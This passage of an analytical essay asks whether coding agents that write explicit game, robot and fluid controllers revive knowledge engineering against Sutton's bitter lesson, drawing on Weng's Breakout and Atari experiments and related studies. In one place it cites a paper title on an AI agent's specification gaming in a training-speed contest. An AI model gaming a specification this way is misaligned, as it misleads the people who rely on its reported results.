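# Do narrow systems built by general AI models confirm or overturn the bitter lesson?

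## The bitter lesson and the question raised by machine-built specialists

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the long run, general methods that scale with computation outperform methods built on human knowledge of a particular domain. Rich Sutton (2019) presented it in the essay *The Bitter Lesson* as the biggest lesson of seventy years of AI research. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The essay has shaped how many researchers think about their work. When MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported on a lecture by Sutton in May 2026, it described the lesson in much the same way.

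A general method, in this sense, works across many domains and improves with more computation, without anyone having to rewrite the program for each domain. Sutton names two kinds, search and learning. A search program tries many possibilities, works out their consequences and keeps the best. A learning program adjusts itself to data or to the results of its own attempts.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton's argument starts from the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades and which he expects to keep falling. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, it buys 32 times as much after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty. An hour of a chess master's time gets no cheaper over the same period. Sutton doesn't state this second premise, but his argument needs it, because if expertise became cheaper as fast as computation did, the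 falling price of computation would give no reason to prefer one over the other.

Sutton argues that most researchers have worked as if their computing power would stay fixed. If it did, adding human knowledge would be reasonable, because it would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, massively more computation becomes available. The right approach therefore depends on whether a researcher wants the best system at the end of the project or ten years later.

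Sutton observes that built-in knowledge always helps at first and satisfies the person who builds it in, but later stops improving the system. A computer a thousand times faster runs the same hand-written rules more quickly, but the results are no better. Hand-built parts can also hold back progress, because they complicate a system and make it harder to apply search or learning to the whole. Sutton expects this to keep happening partly because the world is endlessly complex, so the list of facts worth building in has no end. He thinks researchers would do better to build in only the methods that can find such facts.

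Chess is the essay's first example. A classical chess program searches through its own possible moves, the replies to each, and so on to some depth, then scores the positions where the search stops. Faster hardware allows a deeper search, while human knowledge goes mostly into the scoring. Most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods that drew on human understanding of the game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with massive search on special hardware, and those researchers, Sutton writes, "were not good losers". They answered that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way.

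Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on the essay that Deep Blue also had a great deal of chess knowledge built in. At its peak it evaluated about 200 million positions a second, and it scored them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. For example, a pawn in front of a rook normally blocks it, but one feature gave the rook about half the value it would have had on an unblocked file if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. The designers thought this feature was critically important in the second game against Kasparov.

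So Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, was a hybrid. DeepMind's AlphaZero, built some two decades later, is a clearer example of the bitter lesson because it had no hand-made features and learned by playing against itself, starting from the rules of the game. Nielsen guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten anything built like AlphaZero in 1997. If he is right, chess does support Sutton, but rules about rooks and pawns were well worth having in 1997, and it took another twenty years before a program could do without them.

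### Three claims under one name

People who cite the bitter lesson often treat three separate claims as one. The first is historical. In chess, and in the essay's other cases, approaches that relied on human knowledge led early and later lost to approaches that relied on computation. The second is the economic explanation of that pattern, given above in the argument about prices and time horizons. The third is advice that researchers should put their effort into search and learning and stop writing down what they know about the domain.

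A person can accept one of these without the others. Someone might accept the pattern but suspect that it depends partly on which cases were chosen. Nielsen notes that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and that human understanding has contributed far more than faster hardware to progress in factoring whole numbers. Nielsen thinks it is no answer to say that calculators and factoring are not AI, because "AI" then comes to mean whatever hand-written programs are bad at. That seems a fair objection to the broadest form of the pattern, though it doesn't affect the cases Sutton discusses.

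The advice depends on timing as well as on the pattern and the explanation. General methods win "ultimately", but Nielsen asks whether that means in five years, twenty or a hundred. Somebody who has to deliver a working product in eighteen months may be right to write rules, even if Sutton's history is entirely true. Researchers tend to go straight from the history to the advice. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a paper on the use of AI agents for business work, accepts that domain-specific tools and guardrails will remain important in the near term. It then warns that they fix failures one instance at a time, that this risks repeating the mistake described in the bitter lesson, and that history suggests general methods will win in the end.

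The term "bitter lesson" is also used for a stronger claim. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "soft" reading, which is roughly the historical pattern, from a "hard" one on which "scale is all you need". The history does not establish the hard reading, and Sutton's own examples do not fit it well. Sutton grants that modern vision networks still build in convolution (applying the same small filter at every place in an image) and certain invariances, though they have much less built-in structure than earlier vision systems did.

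Sutton's economic explanation is the claim that matters most for machine-built systems, and it assumes that engineering labour is human and stays scarce while computation gets cheaper. Sutton allows that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but says they conflict in practice because "Time spent on one is time not spent on the other." This is researchers' time, and it is also what the essay says the losing approach finally wastes. The psychological commitments that keep people loyal to that approach are researchers' too, and wherever knowledge enters a system in the essay, a person has put it there by hand.

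The roboticist Rodney Brooks, an early critic, replied within the month that the better lesson is to count the total cost of any solution, and that every solution so far had required substantial human ingenuity. A method that spares people one kind of ingenuity may demand another, such as designing new hardware for each new problem. Brooks and Sutton disagree about how much human effort the winning methods save, but both assume that people supply the effort.

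### Knowledge engineering and expert systems

The losing approach in Sutton's history is knowledge engineering, which means building a system by explicitly writing domain knowledge into it as rules, features or procedures. Deep Blue's 8,000 features are an example. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (Ross King, 2026) uses the term in an older, narrower sense, to mean getting knowledge out of human experts and putting it into a formal representation.

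Its best-known product was the expert system, a program intended to use the knowledge of human specialists in one narrow field. Ted Senator (2026) describes the usual design in *Implications for AI Research*. The knowledge took the form of production rules, which state that if certain conditions hold, a certain conclusion or action follows. A separate component, the inference engine, chained the rules together to handle each case. The same engine could serve many fields, but each field needed its own rules. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from chemical data, MYCIN diagnosed illness, and R1, also known as XCON, configured minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. By 1985 companies were putting about a billion dollars a year into the technology.

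Expert systems lost ground for several reasons. They were brittle, giving unreliable answers at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered. They could not learn, though the world they described kept changing, and they coped badly with incomplete or uncertain information. Above all, they were expensive to build and maintain. Experts often could not say how they reached their judgements, and when they could, turning their answers into formal rules took long collaboration with specialists in the technique. King describes this problem, which researchers came to call the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Some firms sold "shells", which were inference engines with no rules inside. According to Senator, shells never became a viable business because customers wanted systems that already held the knowledge of their field, and acquiring that knowledge was the major expense. Expert systems also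 disappointed for reasons unrelated to technique or cost. For example, diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnosed well did not save doctors much work.

### When computation supplies the engineer

A general model is a large trained model that can attempt tasks in many domains without anyone rebuilding it for each. Large language models are the most familiar example, though Sutton, in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, rejected the view that they are a good starting point for learning from experience. A coding agent is a general model that writes, runs and revises code in a loop, using the results as feedback. It can now build specialist systems, meaning programs or small trained networks for one narrow task. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Jiayi Weng (2026) had a coding agent write and rewrite an ordinary program for the Atari game Breakout until the program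 reached the maximum score of 864. Weng calls this process heuristic learning. The final program contains no neural network. It uses geometry to predict where the ball will land and special rules to get out of repetitive loops, much like the heuristics programmers wrote by hand in the 1980s.

The puzzle predates the experiments. In *where the bitter lesson ends*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2024), applied Sutton's advice to self-driving cars. He argued that because humans learn about traffic cones from data, with no reference to them in their DNA, a driving program should have no reference to them in its code. The same post describes humanity's one engineering project as building better engineers than humans, and adds, "After that, the thing we built can do the engineering." Together, these ideas raise the question of whether a rule about traffic cones would still go against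 Sutton's advice if a machine engineer wrote it.

Sutton's explanation gives no clear answer. In his account, knowledge loses to computation because the hours spent writing it down stay expensive while computation gets cheaper. But if a general model can do that work, its price is largely the price of running the model, which falls as computation gets cheaper or models get more efficient. The conflict over researchers' time weakens too. An agent writing rules for Breakout takes no time from a researcher working on learning algorithms, although it does use computation that could have gone to something else, including training. With the cost difference gone or much reduced, the explanation no longer implies that explicit knowledge must lose, but it doesn't imply that it will win either. The historical pattern is not much help, because people wrote down the knowledge in the cases the essay describes.

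One reading is that machine-built specialists bring back knowledge engineering, the approach that would lose according to the bitter lesson. On this view, the finished system succeeds because it contains explicit knowledge of one domain, and adding that knowledge and keeping it in order, the old obstacle, now takes less labour. King argues that language models can overcome this knowledge-acquisition bottleneck and make a new generation of expert systems possible. Weng argues that many heuristics were useful all along but took too much work for people to maintain.

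On the compiled-output reading, the general learner is still the real method, and specialist systems are fixed products of it that take little compute to run. The general learner is like a compiler, which translates source code once into a form that a machine can run many times. All the discovery happens in the general model and its search, and the specialist system is the output when that search ends.

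An experiment in Craftax, a survival game that researchers use as a test environment, shows what such a product can look like. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026), a language model searched for a program that would turn a list of goals into a way of playing. The search used only lists of two to four stages. The researchers then ran the program without further tuning on new lists of up to eight stages, and it did about as well as a separate model-guided search for each task. Holders of the two readings can agree on all of this, but one will emphasize the explicit program that played the game and the other the model that found it.

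Forecasters need to know which reading is right because each suggests a different trend to extrapolate. If the specialists succeed mainly because of explicit knowledge, progress should come field by field, fastest where people or machines can write the relevant knowledge down and test it. A forecast based only on how well general models perform when used directly could then miss a good part of that progress. If the specialists succeed mainly because of the general learner, forecasters can rely mostly on trends in general models and the computation behind them, and good specialists should appear in one field after another as the models improve. The answer may also depend on the forecast's time horizon. Nielsen complained that "ultimately" leaves open whether domain knowledge, computation or a hybrid is the best approach over the next five to ten years, and many forecasts of AI progress look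 no further ahead than that.

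## How a general model builds a narrow system

A coding agent seldom produces a good specialist system on its first attempt. Weng initially asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for a strategy that solved Breakout. The result was mediocre, and the low score gave little idea of what to fix. The agent might have confused left with right, misread the ball's position, scored its games wrongly or picked a poor strategy, and any of these mistakes would have produced similar results. The high scores came after Weng told Codex to run a continuing cycle of experiments and keep records of them, with the game-playing program as only one of its outputs.

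### The build loop

The agent starts by trying each action, looking at what the game returns and working out what the numbers or pixels mean. It then writes code that turns the raw observations into useful quantities, such as the position of the ball, and a policy, the code that chooses actions. It plays complete games and records the score, the settings and a note for every attempt. After a bad game, it looks through the log or the video for the cause, edits the code and plays again. Before it accepts a revision, it simplifies the code where it can and runs regression tests, which check that whatever worked before still works. It keeps the best version so far, so a bad edit wastes little more than the time spent trying it.

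Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, used a loop of this kind to control simulated fluids, and they wrote it as an update rule:

*c*ₖ₊₁ = *A*(*c*ₖ, *τ*ₖ, *J*(*c*ₖ), *L*ₖ)

Here *c*ₖ is the current program, *τ*ₖ the record of what happened when it ran, *J*(*c*ₖ) its score, and *L*ₖ a ledger of everything tried so far, including the ideas that failed. *A* is the coding agent, which reads this evidence and decides how to edit the program. In ordinary neural-network training, *A* would be a formula that moves every weight a little in the direction that improves the score. One edit by the agent can change the whole structure of the program, but it isn't guaranteed to help, which is why the ledger and the tests matter.

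The loop needs few components. In *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a problem description, a starting solution and a script that scored solutions. One problem was to pack 26 circles to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. After 16.6 hours, the agent beat the best published result, though only in the sixth decimal place. Agents tended to stop once their solution seemed good enough, but a single line in the prompt that raised the target score made them resume.

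The agent can't easily replace the scoring script. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, tested this on segmentation, the task of marking the pixels that belong to an organ or a lesion. They measured success with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with an expert's marking to 1 for a perfect match. Their agents first built segmentation programs and then tried to improve the output on new images. When the researchers told an agent its true Dice score after each of five attempts, the average rose from 0.659 to 0.790. Agents that could only look at pictures of their own output reached 0.689. In 2,107 cases where one of these agents changed its output, it rated the new version higher 91% of the time, but the new version was better only half the time. The true score requires an expert's marking, so nobody would have it for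 a new patient. Games and simulators give a score after every run, which is probably one reason so many of the striking results come from them.

Weng calls this whole procedure "heuristic learning" when it is used to revise software. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), a paper about a competition between game-playing programs written by agents, uses nearly the same definition. Weng compares heuristic learning with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network. Both repeat a cycle of observation, action, feedback and update. But heuristic learning can use logs, videos and failed tests as feedback as well as rewards, and its memory is a set of files that a person can read or delete. It can still forget, for example when a new rule fixes one failure but breaks an older case. Weng uses the term "heuristic system" for everything the agent maintains, including the tests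 and records, so a single rule does not qualify.

### Four kinds of product

A loop like this can yield four different products, which are easy to confuse because all are narrow in some way.

The clearest case is a narrow system with explicit rules that runs without the general model that built it. Weng's finished Breakout program, for example, plays without Codex. It counts as knowledge engineering even though a machine wrote its rules.

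A finished file can look like a small neural model and still be the product of knowledge engineering. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three general models to write the numerical weights of a question-answering model directly, with no training. When the models could choose the design, all three wrote down facts in plain sentences, such as that hollow bones make birds light enough to fly, and compiled them into a table of numbers. Each row of the table comes from a sentence that somebody could read and correct. The best table correctly answered 54.4% of four-option school science questions, compared with 82.1% for a small pretrained language model that the researchers had trained further on the same kind of question.

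An agent can also train a small network. In the main experiment by Cao and colleagues, the agents wrote code to prepare the images and train a network from scratch on an ordinary processor. On nine two-dimensional tasks, their best programs averaged a Dice score of 0.602, compared with 0.605 for nnU-Net, a standard segmentation framework trained on a graphics processor. The agents' specialised networks get most of their competence from fitting weights to labelled images, so they are not knowledge engineering in any strong sense. The agents did make design choices, as any machine-learning engineer does, but nnU-Net has more human knowledge built into it. It encodes rules of thumb, accumulated over years, for preparing images, training networks and cleaning up segmentations.

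A harness keeps the general model in the finished system, where it makes the decisions while the code around it controls what it sees and does. According to the blogger qingze's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, people build harnesses for Pokémon because models that work from screenshots often can't tell a walkable tile from a wall. Builders therefore read the exact coordinates from the game's memory and pass them to the model. The result then measures the engineer's work together with the model's. Although the general model does the rest, this code counts as knowledge engineering because it contains knowledge of one game.

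Other harnesses are much less tied to a domain. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has at its centre a 3,167-line file that matches patterns by explicit rules. Those rules are hand-built, but the agent can write software for fluid control or medical imaging, so it is narrow only if programming itself counts as the domain.

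Finally, a general model can call a specialist system as a tool. Whether the tool counts as knowledge engineering depends on what it contains. A table of permitted drug doses would count, but a trained network would not. Cao and colleagues gave some agents access to MedSAM, a network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of medical images. Access changed the average Dice score on six tasks by only 0.005. They also had agents train their own tool to estimate the quality of a segmentation without an expert's marking. This tool distinguished easy images from hard ones but was bad at ranking several attempts at the same image, and the agents that used it did hardly better than agents that judged by eye.

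Narrow systems differ in how they get their domain knowledge and in whether they still need the general model, and these two differences are enough to classify most of them. A system is knowledge engineering if a person or a model wrote that knowledge down, rather than a training process putting it into weights. Whether the general model still has to run when the system is in use affects the cost and whether the specialist has really replaced anything.

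### Breakout, from 387 to 864 points

Weng maintains EnvPool, a library of game environments for reinforcement learning. The experiments began when Weng needed to check that the games behaved correctly, but running a neural network for every check took too many resources. Weng therefore asked Codex, using the model GPT-5.4, to write rules that would play well enough to reach the interesting parts of each game.

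In Breakout the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, and the ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Codex found the ball, the paddle and the bricks by their colours on the screen. It then searched the console's 128 bytes of memory for bytes that changed along with these objects. Its first controller predicted where the ball would come down, allowing for bounces off the side walls, and moved the paddle there. This controller scored 99 points, and a later version scored 387.

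At a score of 387, the program was good at returning the ball, but it had settled into a repeating path that hit no new bricks. Weng remarks that a person might have kept making the returns more accurate. Codex studied the video and the last few dozen steps of the game, concluded that nothing was disturbing the ball's path, and added a loop breaker. After 1,024 steps without a point, the program now shifts its aim by 12 pixels to one side, then by 12 to the other, then by six each way, so that the ball leaves the paddle differently. The score rose to 507.

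The program next failed on fast balls low on the screen. It had been aiming six steps ahead of the ball's sideways movement, which carried the paddle too far when the ball was fast. Codex cut the lead to three steps for fast balls, and the score jumped to 839.

The last 25 points took more trial and error, and many of the changes Codex tried did nothing. The useful one restricted the loop breaker. Once the score reaches 432, which means the first wall is gone, the program reduces the shift in aim over the ball's last eight steps to the paddle, multiplying it by *t*/8 when *t* steps remain. The shift shrinks to nothing as the ball arrives, so it no longer pulls the paddle out of position while the last few bricks remain. Codex also added a two-pixel correction for the delay between an action and the paddle's movement. This version scored the maximum of 864 in three games out of three.

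Weng published commands that reproduce all four scores from one file by switching the mechanisms on and off, so anyone can check what each change contributed. But each command plays only one game, and the command for the 864 score allows four times as many steps as the others, so part of the final improvement might come from the longer game. The longer game doesn't affect the two large jumps.

Codex later adapted the controller to work from screen images alone, and that version reached 864 after about 14,500 steps. The step count is less impressive than it seems, as Weng notes, because it covers only the transfer of an existing solution. Codex had already discovered the geometry, the loop breaker and the late-game rule in the version that read the console's memory, and it only had to replace the code that located the objects.

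An earlier loop of this kind, from Stanford, needed a lot of help. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) also had a language model improve Python programs for Atari games, and their Breakout program scored 353. But the researchers divided the program into functions in advance, with one to predict the ball's path and another to choose the action, and used a separate tool to supply the position and speed of every object. They also wrote hints for different levels of performance, including high-level winning strategies. Their Pong program scored 7 points with feedback from short stretches of play alone, and reached the maximum of 21 when they added the score of a full game and the staged hints.

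### Ant

Ant is a simulated four-legged body with eight joints, and the score depends mainly on how well it runs. Whether it falls over or drifts sideways depends on the dynamics of its body, so the simple geometry that worked in Breakout does not help. Weng told Codex to record every round and keep raising the score, using any method except training a neural network.

In Codex's first design, each leg followed a repeating wave, with left and right legs in opposite phase, and a standard feedback controller pushed the joints towards the angles set by the wave. This design averaged about 2,290 points over five runs. Adding corrections for turning and a more complicated wave raised the score to 3,162. A broad search over the controller's settings didn't reliably improve on that, so Codex changed the design.

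It added model predictive control, which means planning a short way ahead at every step. The program starts from the rhythmic gait and generates dozens of short sequences of small corrections. It tries each sequence in a copy of the physics simulator, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. The score went to 3,636 at once and to 6,146 after further tuning. The 6,146 came from a single run, and the score averaged 6,006 when Weng repeated the test over five runs. The same combination of gait and planning averaged 11,837 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Weng describes both results as in the range of common deep reinforcement learning scores.

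The planning makes Ant a less pure example of knowledge engineering than Breakout. The gait is explicit knowledge about walking, but the biggest gains came after Codex added search, one of Sutton's two general methods. The controller also has a working model of its own body, which many reinforcement learning systems lack. In one version it tried 48 sequences of eight steps, or 384 simulated steps for every real one, and the step counts in Weng's log include only the real ones. In their fluid experiments, Garnier and colleagues disqualified any controller that copied the simulator to look ahead.

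### The unattended Atari batch

Weng followed the Breakout and Ant runs closely. To test the method without that attention, Weng ran it on all 57 games of a standard Atari set. Codex worked on each game three times using screen images and three times with access to the console's memory, for a total of 342 separate runs. Nobody gave it hints during the runs. Every run had the same instructions, which forbade training a network or reading the game's source code and required Codex to count every step it played, including those it used for debugging. Codex had a budget of 20 million frames and was not to stop early just because its score had levelled off. After each new best score, it had to simplify the code and check that the score held.

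Weng reports human-normalised scores, usually defined as a linear scale on which random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Weng compares the program's scores with those of two implementations of PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning method.

| Median over the 57 games | About 1 million steps | About 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, screen images | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Codex, console memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
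| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | clearly lower than Codex | about 0.88 |
| PPO, CleanRL | clearly lower than Codex | about 0.92 |

The programs were well ahead early on, but PPO had overtaken them by ten million steps. Weng gives two other figures that favour Codex more. With the better of the two input modes for each game, Codex's median is 0.83, against 0.80 and 0.98 for the two PPO implementations. With the best single run for each game, it is 1.18. But the best of six runs overstates the performance of any method whose results vary by luck, and Weng says this comparison doesn't replace a strict one. I put most weight on the table, which shows explicit programs learning faster at first and finishing slightly behind.

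Results also differed widely between games, which the medians don't show. The programs did relatively well on Asterix, Centipede, Skiing and Tennis, among others. PPO was much stronger on Atlantis, Video Pinball, Road Runner and several more. On Breakout and Boxing, both approaches far exceeded human scores.

The oddest result is from Montezuma's Revenge, a game known to be hard for reinforcement learning because the player must make a long sequence of correct moves before earning any points. An earlier search by Codex got closer to the first key but never scored. In the unattended batch, one run reached 400 points with a policy that was just a route of 86 macro-actions, each a short fixed series of moves. The route is essentially open-loop, meaning that the program plays it back without reacting to the screen, so it could not adjust if an enemy were in a different place. Weng presents the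 result as a boundary case and concludes that such games need programs that can search, remember and recover from mistakes.

### What the step count leaves out

All these comparisons measure learning by the number of steps played in the game. They leave out the computation Codex used to read logs, watch videos and write code, as Weng acknowledges. A PPO network does many updates that each take little computation, while a coding agent runs a very large model over a long record of its own work, so an equal number of steps doesn't show that the two used equal computation.

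Garnier and colleagues gave a coding agent, Codex, and reinforcement learning systems the same simulation budget on 13 fluid-control tasks. The agent's explicit controllers beat the best of the trained networks on eight tasks, matched it on two and lost on three. Model charges for Codex averaged $11.90 per task. On one task, controlling waves in a falling liquid film, Codex read about 21 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), nearly all of them stored text it had already read.

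Counting simulation steps makes sense for fluids, and perhaps more so for physical robots, because twelve dollars is not much when each simulation is slow and expensive. It makes less sense for Atari, where a step costs almost nothing. Kuang and colleagues report that their program took 91 minutes to reach 353 points in Breakout, while their ordinary PPO baseline took about three hours to reach 443. But they note that a highly optimised reinforcement learning system, playing 32 games at once, can reach about 450 in 33 minutes.

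These experiments also don't show whether agents would choose to write explicit rules. Weng's instructions banned neural networks. Garnier and colleagues also banned them, to keep the controllers readable, though they say the agents could have written them. Cao and colleagues compared agents that could train networks with agents limited to classical methods. On two-dimensional images, the agents that could train networks did better in all 22 matched comparisons, by an average of 0.113 in Dice score. On three-dimensional scans, where training on an ordinary processor is slow, the classical programs did slightly better.

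### Weng's doubt about ImageNet

Weng limits heuristic learning to problems whose solutions code can express. Weng cannot imagine an agent writing pure Python, with no neural network, that solves ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand categories. For robots, Weng therefore suggests using small networks for perception and explicit code for rules, safety limits and recovery, with a language model revising the code.

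Explicit code can handle some perception. Weng's program for the first-person shooter VizDoom finds enemies and supplies with colour thresholds and simple shape analysis, and it averaged 557 points over ten runs. On medical images, which are a harder test, the classical programs that agents wrote for Cao and colleagues used no neural network and reached 82% of nnU-Net's Dice score on two-dimensional images and 88% on three-dimensional scans. This is better than I would have guessed from Weng's remark, but the results varied widely. On one set of heart ultrasounds, the best classical program scored 0.876 against 0.921 for nnU-Net. On another, which required finding masses inside the heart, it scored 0.483 against 0.804. Each of these programs also looks for only a few known structures in one kind of scan, whereas an ImageNet program has to recognise a thousand kinds of object from any angle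 and in any light.

Ok and Lee ran the closest test of Weng's doubt, and it supports the doubt. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, where guessing gets 10% right. Networks whose weights Claude Opus 5.5 wrote by hand got between 21% and 28%, and the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 got just under 30% with one of the designs. When Opus was given a vocabulary of common image patches in place of raw pixels, its networks reached only 29.7%, while ordinary training on the same patches reached 58.7%. Ok and Lee's explanation is that a language model can state what a word means but not what a filter value at a certain pixel means. Their results on text fit this explanation. Networks that Opus wrote to sort news articles by topic, without seeing any articles, got about 84% right, and training from scratch needed thousands of labelled articles to do as well.

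Their image test was stricter than the build loop in one respect, because the model could look at sample images but couldn't analyse them with code, which a coding agent would normally do first. An agent with that freedom might do better than 30%, but it would still score far below a trained network, because networks learn this task easily. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest in which agents try to shorten the training of a CIFAR-10 network. The network that Claude Fable 5 started from already reached 94% after 1.98 seconds of training on one graphics processor.

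Agents can also write code on top of a trained network. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026), an agent adapts a vision model by editing its final part. It might shift a value or remove a direction from the numbers that part works with, and it must be able to explain each edit. The edits are explicit, but a trained network still turns the pixels into meaningful features. Judging by these experiments, Weng's doubt holds for recognising objects in ordinary photographs, and an agent that needs a specialist for that job would do better to train one.

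## The case that knowledge engineering has returned

The argument that machine-built specialists bring back knowledge engineering has four steps:

1. Explicit systems lost to learned ones mainly because people could not afford to write and maintain them.
2. Coding agents remove that cost.
3. Without that cost, explicit systems can match learned ones.
4. So the approach that the bitter lesson dismissed is viable again.

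The first two steps come from Weng. Gary Marcus, who has argued for decades that AI needs explicit symbols as well as neural networks, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument that doesn't depend on cost.

### Cheaper upkeep or symbolic structure

Weng's version is about how hard rules are to maintain. Someone adds a rule to fix one case, and the next day it breaks another. They add exceptions until nobody dares to delete anything. Weng compares this with spinning thread by hand, which one person can do but which becomes prohibitively expensive at scale. Spinning machines changed that, and Weng thinks coding agents do the same for rules. Weng proposes using rules to absorb new experience quickly and periodically training a network on the data they produce, but doesn't claim that rules beat networks in general.

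Marcus bases his version of the case on the source code of Claude Code, which Anthropic accidentally exposed in March 2026 by including an internal debugging file in a routine update, as Axios reported in *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). In April Marcus drew attention to the file print.ts, which is largely one if-then conditional with 486 branch points, nested up to twelve levels deep. He argued that Anthropic wrote it this way because language models are too erratic to trust when a pattern has to be matched exactly. He calls the result neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and concludes, "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He adds that investors should take note, because a few well-chosen pieces of symbolic AI can achieve much more than scaling alone.

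Weng claims that explicit rules have become easy to maintain, and Marcus claims that explicit structure is what makes the best systems capable. Either could be right without the other. If agents turned out to be bad at maintaining large sets of rules, Weng's argument would fail, but people could still write the symbolic parts that Marcus values. If Claude Code worked just as well with most of its explicit code removed, Marcus would be wrong about Claude Code, but Weng's Breakout program would still get the maximum score.

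### Whether explicit systems lost on cost

Expert systems partly support the first premise, since acquiring knowledge was their major expense. But a larger budget would only have paid for more interviews with the same experts, who often could not explain their judgements.

Some domains may therefore be impossible to describe explicitly, however much effort goes into it. Coding agents and general models make this easier to test, because writing with them takes almost no human labour. The clearest case so far is image recognition. When Ok and Lee asked Claude models to write the weights of a network for tiny photographs, no design reached 30% accuracy. The designs did poorly, even though writing them took almost no labour, because the models could not state the knowledge the network needed.

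Flow control, which means acting on a moving fluid, for example with small jets to reduce drag or calm waves, is evidence against a return to knowledge engineering. Becktepe, Franz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* that these controllers are hard to design by hand because the flows are nonlinear and have very many variables. The builder of an expert system would have had trouble finding an expert who could supply the rules. Coding agents nevertheless found short, explicit rules for these flows by trial and error in a simulator, so a rule can exist even where no expert can state it.

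The first premise passes this test if "cost" includes discovering rules as well as writing and maintaining them. That changes the premise considerably. Discovery by repeated trial is a kind of search, so the amended premise credits the rules partly to a method the bitter lesson favors. The amended premise still doesn't cover photographs, where the problem seems to be the form of the knowledge.

Chess also poses a problem for the premise. Deep Blue's team built in some 8,000 features, and a later program that learned by playing against itself needed none of them. A defender could reply that 8,000 was too few, and that an agent able to keep writing features would have produced better ones. That may be true, but it is a guess about how an experiment would turn out, and the premise requires it to be right in at least some of the domains where learning has already beaten hand-written knowledge.

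### What coding agents make cheap

Writing explicit systems has become cheap. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had several language models write rules for eight planning domains, and all the model calls for the paper cost about seven dollars. With DeepSeek R1, the strongest model they used, 25 complete attempts at a domain cost less than 77 cents.

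Upkeep is harder to judge, but Garnier and colleagues ran a small test of it by changing the problems that finished flow controllers had to solve. One controller reduced drag on a cylinder in a stream with a Reynolds number of 100 (a higher number generally means a less orderly flow). At 250, the unchanged controller did badly, scoring −0.618, but after a limited further search the agent found a version that scored 0.243. Another controller used five jets to calm waves in a falling liquid film, and the researchers gave it ten. The agent kept the whole structure and changed four constants, including a delay that it shortened from 11 steps to 8. After about 500 episodes, the adapted controller beat the strongest trained network.

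This result matters because expert systems coped badly when the world they described changed. But each of these transfers was one move to a new configuration, made by an agent that still had the complete record of the original search. The maintenance problem in expert systems came from patches that accumulated over years.

Weng calls that problem "coupling complexity", the number of interdependent states, rules, tests and past constraints an agent must consider at once when making a change. Length is a poor measure of it. A tidy 500-line policy with good tests may be easy to maintain, while 80 lines that all affect one another may be "a time bomb". Stronger models can handle more coupling, and good tests reduce how much they have to handle. But a system that keeps adding rules without ever consolidating old patches into something simpler will eventually become what Weng calls a big ball of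 mud, too complex for any given agent to manage. So the second premise holds only up to some level of complexity, which Weng doesn't specify.

Claude Code is a useful example because it is a large explicit system from a company with excellent coding agents. In *Claude Code Source Leak*, Vaughan (2026) treats the branching and nesting in print.ts as a sign of poor quality and lists a single interface component of 5,005 lines. Marcus concedes in a footnote that the symbolic part is a mess. Vaughan also reports 64,464 lines with no automated tests, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the leak came from the package shipped to users, and companies normally leave tests out of such packages.

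The mess hasn't stopped people from using the product, perhaps because Anthropic doesn't keep the code for long. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has said that none of its code was around six months earlier and that 80% was less than a couple of months old, according to an interview summary in the newsletter Product Tapas. Weng expects agents to make rules worth owning for the long term, while Cherny's team treats explicit code as easy enough to replace that it can be thrown away. This difference matters for the second premise because code that lasts six months can't build up years of expertise, which was the purpose of an expert system.

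### Explicit controllers against trained networks

The best evidence for the third premise is a July 2026 study by Garnier and colleagues, which used 13 simulated flow problems from two public collections. Some, such as liquid sloshing in a tank, are one-dimensional and take little compute, and the largest is a three-dimensional turbulent channel. In each problem, a controller receives some measurements, sets jets, heaters or other devices, and is scored on how well it achieves a goal such as lower drag.

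The explicit and learned controllers had the same measurements, actions, rewards and total number of simulation steps. Steps used in a poor trial counted toward that total even if the agent stopped the trial early. The agents could not read hidden variables or change the simulator. The researchers did not let the agents use neural controllers, so the experiment does not show whether an agent with a free choice would have done better by training a network.

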